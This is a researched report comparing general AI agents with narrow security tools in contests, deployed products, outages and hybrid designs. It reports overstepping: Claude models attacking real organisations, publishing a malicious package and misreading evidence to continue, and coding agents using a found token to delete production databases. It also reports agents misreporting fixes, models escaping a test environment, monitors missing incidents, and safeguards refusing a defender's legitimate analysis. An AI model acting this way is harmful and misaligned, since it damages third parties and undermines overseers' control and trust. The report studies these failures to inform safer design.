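All the finalists used some fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. To see what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on the same projects. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It caught 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow a complicated format.

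Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing had missed, and together they found 22 different ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the language models, because few teams had made major changes to the fuzzing itself. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had information about which code had recently changed and could concentrate on it. The models could also infer from the code what an input had to look like, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form, which a fuzzer would hardly ever produce by chance.

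This is decent evidence that the two kinds of tool complement each other, but it does not show how much each component contributed. Measuring that would require removing the components one at a time, which Zhang and colleagues did not attempt because of the expense.

The three leading teams also gave their models different amounts of freedom. Team Atlanta, the winner, combined many independent ways of finding flaws with eight different patching agents. Trail of Bits wrote fixed workflows and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori let its agents do most of the work. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, against 79% for Trail of Bits. The penalty for inaccurate submissions dropped Theori from second place to third.

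Theori's submission strategy was probably more at fault than its agents, because most of its mistakes came in bursts on one or two projects, so the result is not clearly a victory for fixed workflows. Crashes also distorted the ranking. Trail of Bits and Theori both faded partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse, which finished last, never recovered after the machine that assigned its work ran out of memory. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching agents, warns that any single failure could stop such a system from running continuously. Going silent did more damage in 2025, when a silent system earned nothing, than in 2016, when Mayhem lost little from its long silence.

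### How a patch was checked

Before submitting a patch, the systems typically checked that the program still compiled, that the original input no longer triggered the flaw, and that the project's own tests still passed. The organisers then tested the patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This could expose a patch that blocked one team's input but left another way to reach the same flaw.

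Automatic checks still let through many bad patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple patching agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a minimal agent called MultiRetrieval. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. One fixed the security flaw but also made the program wrongly rewrite certain links while unpacking an archive, a behaviour that no existing test covered.

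The better finalists checked their patches more, for example by trying extra inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzing the patched program or asking a language model to review the patch. Even so, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, which fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had no wrong patches, though it may also have patched easier flaws. The minimal agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models would probably do better. But a fixed check on an agent's proposal can only catch the kinds of damage that somebody wrote a test for.

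The systems have remained useful since the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects, including Android and Linux. The teams had to adapt their software to produce human-readable reports and handle less orderly inputs. Critical infrastructure companies have been slow to adopt the technology, and Theori, one of the finalists, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

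### Agents that had to keep a service running

Contests in which an agent controls a working machine while someone attacks it are the most relevant to the choice between general agents and narrow tools. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had a copy of the same vulnerable Linux machine and 15 minutes to defend it while attacking the other team's copy. One agent attacked and another defended, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had a command line and full administrator permissions, the arrangement that most worries advocates of bounded software.

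A team could win up to 300 points by stealing files from its opponent and up to 200 by keeping its own services available. The 23 matches included 46 attempts at defence.

| Result for the defending agent | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept full availability and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

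Fourteen of the 25 defenders that patched something did not keep their services fully available. Balassone and colleagues found that agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. The strictest measure does not test defence alone, because it also counts matches in which the attacker was too weak to get in.

Availability decided 10 of the 11 matches that had a winner. In each of those 10, the two teams had the same number of points for attacking, and the team whose services had stayed up more won. Neither team patched anything in two of the 10, so patches did not always cause the difference in availability.

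The agents could also make careful repairs. In one match, the defender found a network service running a script in debugging mode, which would have let an intruder run commands. It saved a copy of the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. The machine stayed fully available and no intruder got in. A playbook could have made the same change only if its author had expected that mistake in that script.

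Attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of attempts, while defenders patched a flaw in 54.3%. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when a patch counted as a success only if services also stayed available. Balassone and colleagues conclude that defenders have an advantage by the first standard, but that the difference between the two sides is not statistically significant by the second. Comparing attackers with defenders is loose because patching a flaw and breaking into a machine are different tasks and may not be equally hard. The fall in the defenders' rate is more informative because it compares the same defenders by two standards.

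The experiment was small, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software they used and recommend. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind today's models. A current agent might find more flaws and break fewer services, but nobody can repeat the original matches because Hack The Box closed that part of its platform in June 2025.

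In a later paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Alias Robotics reports that its agent found 41 of 45 hidden answers in one hacking contest and came first. The paper concludes that contests built from static puzzles are now too easy for good agents, and that organisers should switch to matches in which each side attacks and defends.

A vendor test from July 2026 gives newer figures, though it was not a contest. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes an AI agent's attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower, each tested with and without a product that combines a defending agent with a firewall and other conventional defences. The product cut the share of its objectives that the attacker achieved from 79% to 14% on the humanoid and from 75% to 8% on the mower. It detected the intrusions within 8 seconds on the humanoid and 12 seconds on the mower. Because the agent and the conventional defences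 worked together, the figures don't separate their contributions. The humanoid kept operating but the mower halted, which is a good outcome for a machine with blades but would be a poor one for a hospital's database.

### From a contest to a live network

Contests account for the harm of breaking a service much better than most simulators do, but that harm is easier to see in a contest than in a company. The Cyber Grand Challenge measured every program in every round and gave each system data on how its patches had performed. In a company, nobody may know that a change has broken the label-printing program until lorries cannot leave. Contests also tend to give all services equal weight, although some matter far more to a company than others.

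Defenders in a contest know that attackers are present and which software they will target. Most activity on a live network is harmless, and a contest with little harmless activity can't test whether a defender would leave it alone. It also omits much of what makes real intrusions hard to recognise. For example, the AI Cyber Challenge had no equivalent of an intruder who signs in with an employee's password, and patching software would not remove such an intruder.

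The best strategy in a contest also depends on its scoring rules. Doing nothing would have earned third place in 2016 because opponents exploited few of the programs. On a network where one intruder can move from a laptop to every server, leaving the first machine undefended could do far more harm than DARPA's penalty of 100 points a round reflected. An organisation could use its own values for downtime and intrusion in the same formula, but it would have to estimate how often attackers would succeed, whereas the contest's organisers could count successful attacks.

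## Deployed systems: what they catch and how they fail

Contest organisers know about every attack, but nobody does on a live network, so the evidence on deployed systems comes mostly from suppliers' own counts and from the reports companies publish after something goes wrong.

### An agent that looks for what the alerts missed

Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent is a well-documented example of a general model used on live networks. It serves tens of thousands of organisations that use Defender, Microsoft's family of security products. In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) explain how the agent works and how well it performed. Both work for Microsoft, which sells the product.

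The agent starts from an incident, a group of related alerts that Defender's other detectors have raised. Suppose the incident is the credential-theft alert on the accountant's computer. A language model reads short descriptions of Defender's log tables and chooses which to search and how far back. Ordinary code fetches the records that mention the accountant or the computer and condenses repetitive ones into hourly summaries. The model then picks out new names to follow, perhaps the administrator's account, and the search runs once more. Freitas and Gharib settled on two rounds because one round often missed later events, while more than two added noise and cost. This produces a timeline, and the agent adds signs of unusual behaviour and Microsoft's intelligence about the accounts, machines and addresses involved.

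Next the agent forms hypotheses, such as that an intruder used the administrator's login to reach the file server, or that the administrator was doing routine maintenance. It searches the timeline for records that support or contradict each one. It leaves out the existing alerts at this stage, because counting an earlier suspicion as evidence would bias it towards finding an attack. In a second round, the agent either examines the original accounts and machines more closely or investigates newly discovered ones. If it finds malicious activity that the existing alerts don't cover, it writes a new alert with an explanation, the evidence and suggested repairs.

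Ordinary code checks the model's replies at each stage. A reply must follow a set format, use only permitted values and rest on evidence the model received. If a reply fails, the software asks again, and after repeated failures it discards the item (a search plan, a piece of evidence or a finished alert). Freitas and Gharib call this fail-closed suppression. A malfunction may therefore make the agent miss an attack, but it shouldn't cause a false alarm. The checks can confirm that a record exists, but not that the model interpreted it correctly. Most of the agent's false positives came from real but ambiguous records, harmless administrative work that resembled an attack, or unclear customer feedback.

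Over 120 days, customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and marked 871 as correct, a precision of 80.1%. The agent raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Microsoft's experts reviewed a separate sample of 1,764 alerts and judged that 83.7% revealed a stage of the attack that the original alerts had missed, and that 1.5% were redundant or of little value.

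This is good field evidence that a general model finds activity that narrow tools miss, but only in attacks that some detector had already partly caught. If the accountant's intruder had set off no alert, the agent would have had no incident to investigate.

Microsoft produced all these figures itself, and customers graded only a small share of the alerts. Freitas and Gharib give cost data for 90,000 incidents. If 15% of those led to at least one alert, there were at least 13,500 alerts, and customers graded no more than about 8% of them. Precision on the ungraded alerts could be higher or lower. Freitas's earlier *Announcing public preview* (2026) put precision above 85%, so measured precision also seems to depend on when Microsoft measures it.

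Nobody can count the attacks that the agent missed on live networks, so Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents, removed all the alerts about one phase of each attack, and checked whether the agent could rediscover that phase from the remaining records. With GPT-5.4, it found 66% of the hidden activity at 97% precision. When the same model simply judged each record separately, it found 44% at 64% precision. Investigation evidently helped a lot, though ten incidents is a small sample. The live agent used the older GPT-4.1 during the 120 days and may now do better.

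The agent takes a median of 28 minutes to investigate one incident, which costs $2.04 in model usage. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, so the agent would usually be too late to stop the first lateral movement even if it had permission to act. Building the timeline takes 89% of the investigation time on average, and most of that is database work, so a faster model alone wouldn't help much.

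The agent has no such permission. It raises alerts and recommends steps, which Microsoft's documentation tells users to verify, but it does not carry out containment. By the earlier threshold rule, 80% precision would justify containment if a wrong containment does at most four times as much harm as a correct one prevents. For alerts about an intruder's first entry, precision was 72.9%, which lowers the limit to 2.7 times, even though containment at that stage would usually prevent the most damage.

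### A system that acts without asking

Microsoft does let other software contain attacks by itself. Automatic attack disruption, another part of Defender, combines signals from computers, email, accounts and applications to work out which machines and accounts an intruder controls. According to Microsoft's overview, its main actions are blocking a suspicious device or address from communicating with protected machines, disabling an account, and restricting what an account can do on those machines without disabling it. It can also isolate a computer from most of the network for a limited time, though this feature is still in preview. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, which quotes Microsoft's documentation, automatic isolation covers only employees' workstations, so a mistake can't isolate the server that checks everybody's passwords.

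The decisions come from purpose-built models, including decision trees, neural networks and small language models. Each does a fixed job, so together they are a large set of narrow tools, even though they use some of the same technology as a general agent.

Microsoft requires confidence of 99% or higher for containment, meaning a detector's precision in real use, based on past results rather than a model's own estimate. New detectors first run in audit mode, without taking action, and Microsoft then releases them gradually. Customers can undo every action and can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against exemptions.

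So the published error rate is at most 1%, compared with about 20% for the Dynamic Threat Detection Agent and roughly 30% of containments in the OpenSec simulation. The comparison is unfair to the agent because customers graded its alerts, while Microsoft classified attack disruption's detections itself, partly with machine learning. A system can also reach 99% by acting only in the clearest cases. The percentage doesn't show how many attacks continued undisturbed or how many people the system wrongly locked out. In 50,000 containments, a 1% error rate would mean 500 wrongful actions.

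Microsoft (2026) describes a real intrusion in which the system acted against five compromised accounts. This blocked thousands of attempts to log in or reach other machines and slowed the attack considerably. The containment was correct but incomplete. The intruder had created extra local accounts on compromised machines, and the attack continued into a fifth day.

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that under certain conditions an attacker could turn automatic containment against every user account.

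### When a rule update brings down the network

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's endpoint tool crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained only rules describing behaviour for the tool to watch, with no new program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company wanted to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update was therefore an attempt to help a narrow tool keep up with unfamiliar attacks.

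CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the rules and the program that applied them. Each rule of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch had been there since February. It did no harm at first because the early tests and the first four rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. One of two rules released in July had a specific criterion in that field instead. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed. Because it ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the rule because it was written as if the program supplied 21 values.

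CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't fix those that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later. The company had long released new versions of the program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but neither protection applied to the rules.

The crashes were an extreme case of known actions with unknown consequences. An owner could have read the tool's full list of actions without learning that it could crash all their computers. No detector had mistaken a harmless program for an attack, and nobody had chosen to contain anything.

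Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 2 July 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces it to one new rule in the company's web application firewall. The rule was running in a simulation mode that records matches and blocks nothing, but it still had to examine every request. Part of the rule amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". When such a pattern fails to match, the program goes back and tries another way of dividing up the text. Matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, and with 20 x's after the equals sign it takes 555. On real traffic, this used up the processors that handled web requests worldwide. Cloudflare had tested which requests the rule would match, but not how much computing power it would need.

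The firewall rule reached every server within seconds, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic. An automatic test raised the alarm three minutes later. After 18 minutes the engineers knew the firewall was responsible, but they couldn't open their control panel because it depended on the services that had failed. Some had also lost access because a security feature had disabled credentials they rarely used. They eventually shut the firewall down worldwide, and traffic recovered 27 minutes after the rule's release.

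Cloudflare normally released software to its own employees first, then to a few customers, and then to everyone. Firewall rules skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks, though this particular rule wasn't urgent. People could change the rules everywhere at once, which made both companies' narrow tools more adaptable but also let one small mistake spread everywhere. The case for narrow tools is incomplete if it rests only on their fixed behaviour, because people and systems keep changing that behaviour.

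After 2019, Cloudflare planned to release rules in stages, but it still made other kinds of updates rapidly. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes a fault in the file that lists which visitor characteristics its bot detector considers. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, which pushed it over a limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare's newer servers crashed and returned errors. The older ones kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them all as bots. Customers who blocked bots therefore blocked real people across many websites at once.

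Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare (2025) was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall needed to inspect a larger part of each request, and engineers introduced that change gradually. They also switched off an internal testing tool, using a system that updates every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old bug, and customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic received errors for about 25 minutes. Separately, Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports that the larger inspection limit caused a surge of false positives that affected customers' traffic, and that the company reversed the increase.

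### Agents in the wrong place

The general agents in the next cases were taking security tests or helping programmers, not defending networks. The cases are still relevant because the agents had powerful tools and misjudged what they were allowed to touch.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each model had a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had deliberately removed the safeguards that normally limit its models' use in cyberattacks.

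Claude Mythos 5 caused one of the incidents after finding instructions for installing software that didn't exist. It created a malicious version and published it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

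In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. By September, Anthropic had tested that belief by rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same evidence without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

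A defending agent wouldn't be ordered to break into anything, but it would still have to judge whether an ambiguous login belonged to an intruder. An agent that prioritised finishing its task might conclude too readily that it did, because that would justify isolating the server. Clear instructions could reduce this risk. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue an attack when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised.

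Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a second model that reads an agent's explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. Another set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, the monitor misclassified everything as simulated.

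An agent can do damage without attacking anyone. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings and vehicles. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into an obstacle. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

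Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains how a job in a test environment could reach live data. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a valid deletion request, which Railway's system carried out as it would have for a person. An owner who had listed only the tools deliberately given to the agent would have missed this possibility, because the token let the agent take actions beyond those tools. Railway later recovered all the data.

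A few weeks earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the live database of his online courses in much the same way while using Claude Code. According to Fortune (2026), a small error in setting up a new laptop led the software to erase the live site when it should only have removed duplicates. The automatic backups disappeared too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev admits that he relied too heavily on the agent and says that recovery took about 24 hours with help from Amazon, his hosting company.

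### Refusal in the middle of an incident

An agent can also fail by declining to work. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a first-hand account from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. It used a malicious dataset to run code on one machine, collected credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Anthropic, OpenAI said five days after Hugging Face's disclosure that some of its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, apparently in the same intrusion.

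Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the intrusion. This is one real example of a general model helping to detect an unusual attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it wanted.

During the investigation that followed, Hugging Face staff first tried to use leading commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It doesn't name the commercial providers.

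These refusals only delayed the analysis, because an alternative was available. If a commercial model had been solely responsible for containment, the same safeguards could have let the intruder continue. The safeguards would also be most likely to be triggered during a serious attack, when the evidence contains the most dangerous material. A company can prepare a second model in advance, as Hugging Face recommends, but it then has to test and maintain both.

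### How the failures compare

| Failure | Trigger | Spread | Time to recover | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A rule that needed a missing value | About 8.5 million computers | Ten days for about 99% | No more than 78 minutes |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | A rule that used too much computing power | Servers worldwide, within seconds | 27 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file for a bot detector | Most core traffic | About three hours | About two hours |
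| Claude tests, 2026 | An open connection and biased reasoning | 15 systems ran the package in the widest case | Nobody can recall copied data | Six months or more for the oldest |
| PocketOS, 2026 | An access token the agent found | One company and its customers | Host recovered all data | About a day at most |

When the narrow tools failed, one faulty rule or file affected every machine that received it, and alarms went off within minutes. The agents failed in fewer places, largely because each worked on one task for one organisation. They could fail in many more if thousands of companies used the same agent. Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company in four separate runs, so copies of a model can repeat one another's mistakes.

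An obvious failure isn't always easy to diagnose. During the November outage, Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a huge attack because the system kept recovering and failing again. It did so because the software rebuilt the faulty file every five minutes, and at first only some of the new versions were bad. The company's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. A security company is used to looking for attackers, which may make its own mistakes harder to recognise.

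The agents' failures in the Claude tests were much harder to notice. Anthropic found the first three in July, the earliest of them dating from April. It found them only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search, and that search missed the January incident, which came to light in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. However, the models left detailed written records of what they had done and why, which helped Anthropic investigate the incidents once it had found them.

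How easily a mistake could be reversed depended more on the action than on the kind of software. Staff can re-enable an account in a minute, but a deleted database may be lost unless there is a copy elsewhere. Undoing the effects can also take much longer than stopping the cause. CrowdStrike withdrew its rule in just over an hour, but its customers needed days to recover.

Each owner must also decide what the software should do when it malfunctions. Microsoft's agent raises no alerts, which is fairly safe because other detectors keep running. Cloudflare's servers stopped passing traffic, so the company now plans to make them use an earlier file or let traffic through unscored. That should prevent some outages, but an attack could get through while the detector is broken.

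### What incident reports can show about rates

An incident report can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and it often explains how the failure happened. For example, the 2019 outage shows that a rule can bring down a network while it is only recording matches, so testing it in audit mode isn't a complete safety test. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times the system could have failed, which reports seldom include.

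Cloudflare's 2019 report counts 476 changes to the company's firewall rules over 60 days, one of which caused a worldwide outage, a rate of about 0.2%. But the report chose those 60 days because they led up to the outage. Cloudflare hadn't had a global outage in the previous six years. At the same pace, six years would have included more than 17,000 rule changes, and the rate would be about 0.006%, less than a thirtieth of the first estimate. The company probably made fewer changes in its earlier years, so the true rate may lie somewhere between the two.

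The Claude incidents produce an even wider range of rates. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. Its wider search covered 481 million transcripts and raised the total to seven, or one in about 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower because most of the additional transcripts came from work in which the model had little chance of reaching a real system. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million showed possible signs of internet access. When Anthropic built a simulated test that offered the opportunity for harm, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. An owner choosing a defensive agent needs to know which of these situations their network resembles.

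Large failures are also more likely to become public than small ones. CrowdStrike couldn't have hidden 8.5 million crashed computers, but when a tool wrongly locks one accountant out for a morning, the result is a call to the help desk and no public report. Narrow tools have also run on enormous numbers of machines for decades, while general agents rarely have permission to contain threats. A simple count of disasters would therefore make narrow tools look worse than they are.

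For the same reason, the lack of a famous disaster caused by a defending agent is weak evidence that such agents are safe. If an agent takes *n* independent actions without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. So 300 clean containments rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, and ruling out rates above one outage in 10,000 containments would take about 30,000. These figures assume that the actions are independent. The CrowdStrike case undermines that assumption, since its first four rules all worked because they happened to avoid the same fault.

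## Designs that put fixed limits around a general agent

Few owners could wait for an agent to build a clean record long enough to rule out rare disasters, but they can limit the harm it does when it is wrong. Hybrid designs do this in four main ways. The agent can write rules that a narrow tool later runs. It can propose actions that go ahead only if a fixed policy permits them. Fixed rules can act first and leave the remaining cases to the agent. Finally, the agent can help train a narrow policy and then take no part in the defence itself.

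### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers met the same problem earlier, with software too complicated to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a solution, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs a machine within safe limits, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when the machine might leave them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

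Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with two programs that sort lists. Engineers have proved that the slow program is correct but can't prove it for the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, while a small verified program stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

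There may be no way to tell whether an aircraft's steering command is the correct one, so Simplex checks only whether the aircraft would still be within its stability margin after carrying it out. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one that uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

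In a network, the general agent would be the complex controller and fixed rules the simple one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority, because the complex software proposes an action but a separate mechanism determines whether it takes effect. An owner could then, in principle, switch to a new model without repeating the whole safety argument, which would be useful when suppliers release new models every few months. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates.

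### A network has no agreed safe state

The simple controller needs a safe state to return to. Engineers agree on what stable flight is, but a network has no equivalent. Disconnecting every machine stops the intruder but also halts the company's work, while leaving them all connected lets the intruder continue. If the intruder with the accountant's password reaches the file server at 2 a.m., a law firm might be willing to disconnect the server until morning, but a hospital that keeps patient records on it might not.

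Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, had to define recovery themselves before they could build an agent to achieve it. They chose six yes-or-no conditions: the defender has contained the attack, worked out its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker's access, hardened the system against a repeat, and restored services. The actions that meet these conditions can conflict. In one of their examples, the defender contains ransomware by disconnecting a server, then copies and wipes its drive before reconnecting it. Users have no service until then, but restoring it sooner could destroy evidence or let the attacker back in.

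Their model also assumes that once a condition becomes true, it stays true. But a real intruder may return after everyone thinks the attack is over. The models in the SecRespond tests often missed ways for an attacker to get back in, so an agent could easily report that a system is safe when it isn't.

Simplex also depends on predicting what a command will do. Engineers can use equations to predict how an aircraft will respond, but they have no equation for predicting that isolating a certain workstation will stop the lorries from leaving the warehouse. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that runtime safeguards usually protect controllers that make continuous adjustments within formal limits, whereas a change to computer infrastructure happens in one step, and the mistake is often in what the command means. The simple controller gets some warning when an aircraft drifts towards its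 limit, but an agent that disables the wrong account sends a valid command that does harm at once.

These differences remove the idea's guarantee, though it can still be useful. *ADMITBench* (2026), which applies the same separation to tests of industrial advice from language models, states that it doesn't inherit the formal safety guarantees of Simplex. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats the adaptation of such methods to language-model agents as an open question. An owner can still choose a fallback for part of a network. For example, many companies could agree that a suspicious laptop should go offline for an hour and then reconnect unless a person objects. Such a rule is much harder to write for the server that checks everybody's passwords.

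### The agent writes rules for a narrow tool

An agent that writes detection rules can spend an hour on each one, because it writes them before the attacks they are meant to stop. Somebody can read each rule before switching it on. A narrow tool then applies the rule in milliseconds and responds the same way every time.

*RuleAutoPilot* describes an agent that writes rules for the intrusion detection system Suricata from recordings of malware traffic. Ordinary software first removes known harmless traffic, which would otherwise distract the model and raise the cost. The agent then drafts a rule, and the software checks that the rule has valid syntax, fires on the malicious traffic and does not fire on a collection of harmless traffic. If the rule fails, the agent gets the details and tries again.

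In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules*, Yamamoto and Katsurai (2026) give the model less to do. The model reads the web requests from an attack on an internet-connected device, identifies the input that the attacker abused, and describes what a malicious value looks like. One program verifies the description, then another converts it into a Suricata rule by a fixed procedure, so the model never writes the rule itself. The method detected attacks on 81.5% of 281 published flaws and raised no false positives on harmless traffic from real devices. That traffic can't represent every network, so an owner would still want to run the rules in audit mode first.

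A detection rule can have valid syntax and still be bad. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), the two best models wrote valid Snort rules 85% to 87% of the time, but the rules relied heavily on matching particular content, ports and protocols, and such rules tend to miss new variants of an attack. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) also reports that valid syntax is a weak sign of quality, since several models produced well-formed rules with poor detection logic.

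The larger limitation is that these methods need a recording of an attack, so they help later victims more than the first. *GenTI* (2026) adds that current methods mostly produce variations on existing rules instead of new rules for unseen attacks. Faster rule-writing also means more frequent changes to narrow tools, and any of these changes could fail as widely as CrowdStrike's update did. An owner therefore needs staged releases even more when an agent writes the rules than when people do.

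### The agent proposes and a fixed policy permits

An agent that responds to an attack in progress can't wait for someone to review a rule. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system in which a language model investigates an alert and then chooses from six types of action: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script prepared in advance. The model supplies only the type of action and its target, such as an address or a username, and never writes the command itself.

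Ordinary software makes three checks before it sends anything to a machine. The action must be on the list, the target must have the right format, and the finished command must use an approved program and contain no dangerous characters. The software also limits how many actions it takes at a time and how soon it can repeat one against the same target. Because every action must be on the list, the owner can read the whole list and remove anything too risky. Removing "delete a file" would be sensible, since quarantine does much the same job and is easier to undo.

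Koutidis and colleagues ran three attacks against a live copy of the system, which used a small open model with 14 billion parameters. The attacks produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions.

| Attack | What the model proposed | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | Block the attacker's address (36 times) | Yes |
| Remote control of a machine | Kill a process (once) | Right action, wrong target |
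| Misuse of a valid account | Block the attacker's address (4 times) | No, it should have disabled the account |

The target for the process had the wrong format, so the software would have rejected the command. But all four proposals to block an address would have passed, because blocking is a permitted action and the address was real. The intruder could then have signed in again from another address with the same password. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for the design because the list kept the model to permitted actions. The list did do that, but the intruder would still have controlled the account.

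The pattern of mistakes also weakens the case for general agents. The only attack the model handled correctly involved repeated failed logins, which a playbook can handle by blocking the address. The model failed on the attack most like the one on the accountant, where judgement was supposed to help most. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the format checks would be no better at detecting them. Automatic checks on patches in the AI Cyber Challenge had a similar weakness.

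The researchers had set the system to require manual approval, and none of the 41 actions ran, so the test can't show how containment would have affected the network. The system took 19 to 58 seconds to go from an alert to a proposed action. In a separate test, a filter that screens text entering and leaving the model raised the share of planted instructions caught from 25% to 94.5%, but it also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. These delays matter mainly against the fastest intruders. Koutidis and colleagues recommend using the system with human approval or a delay.

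### Fixed rules act first and the agent handles the rest

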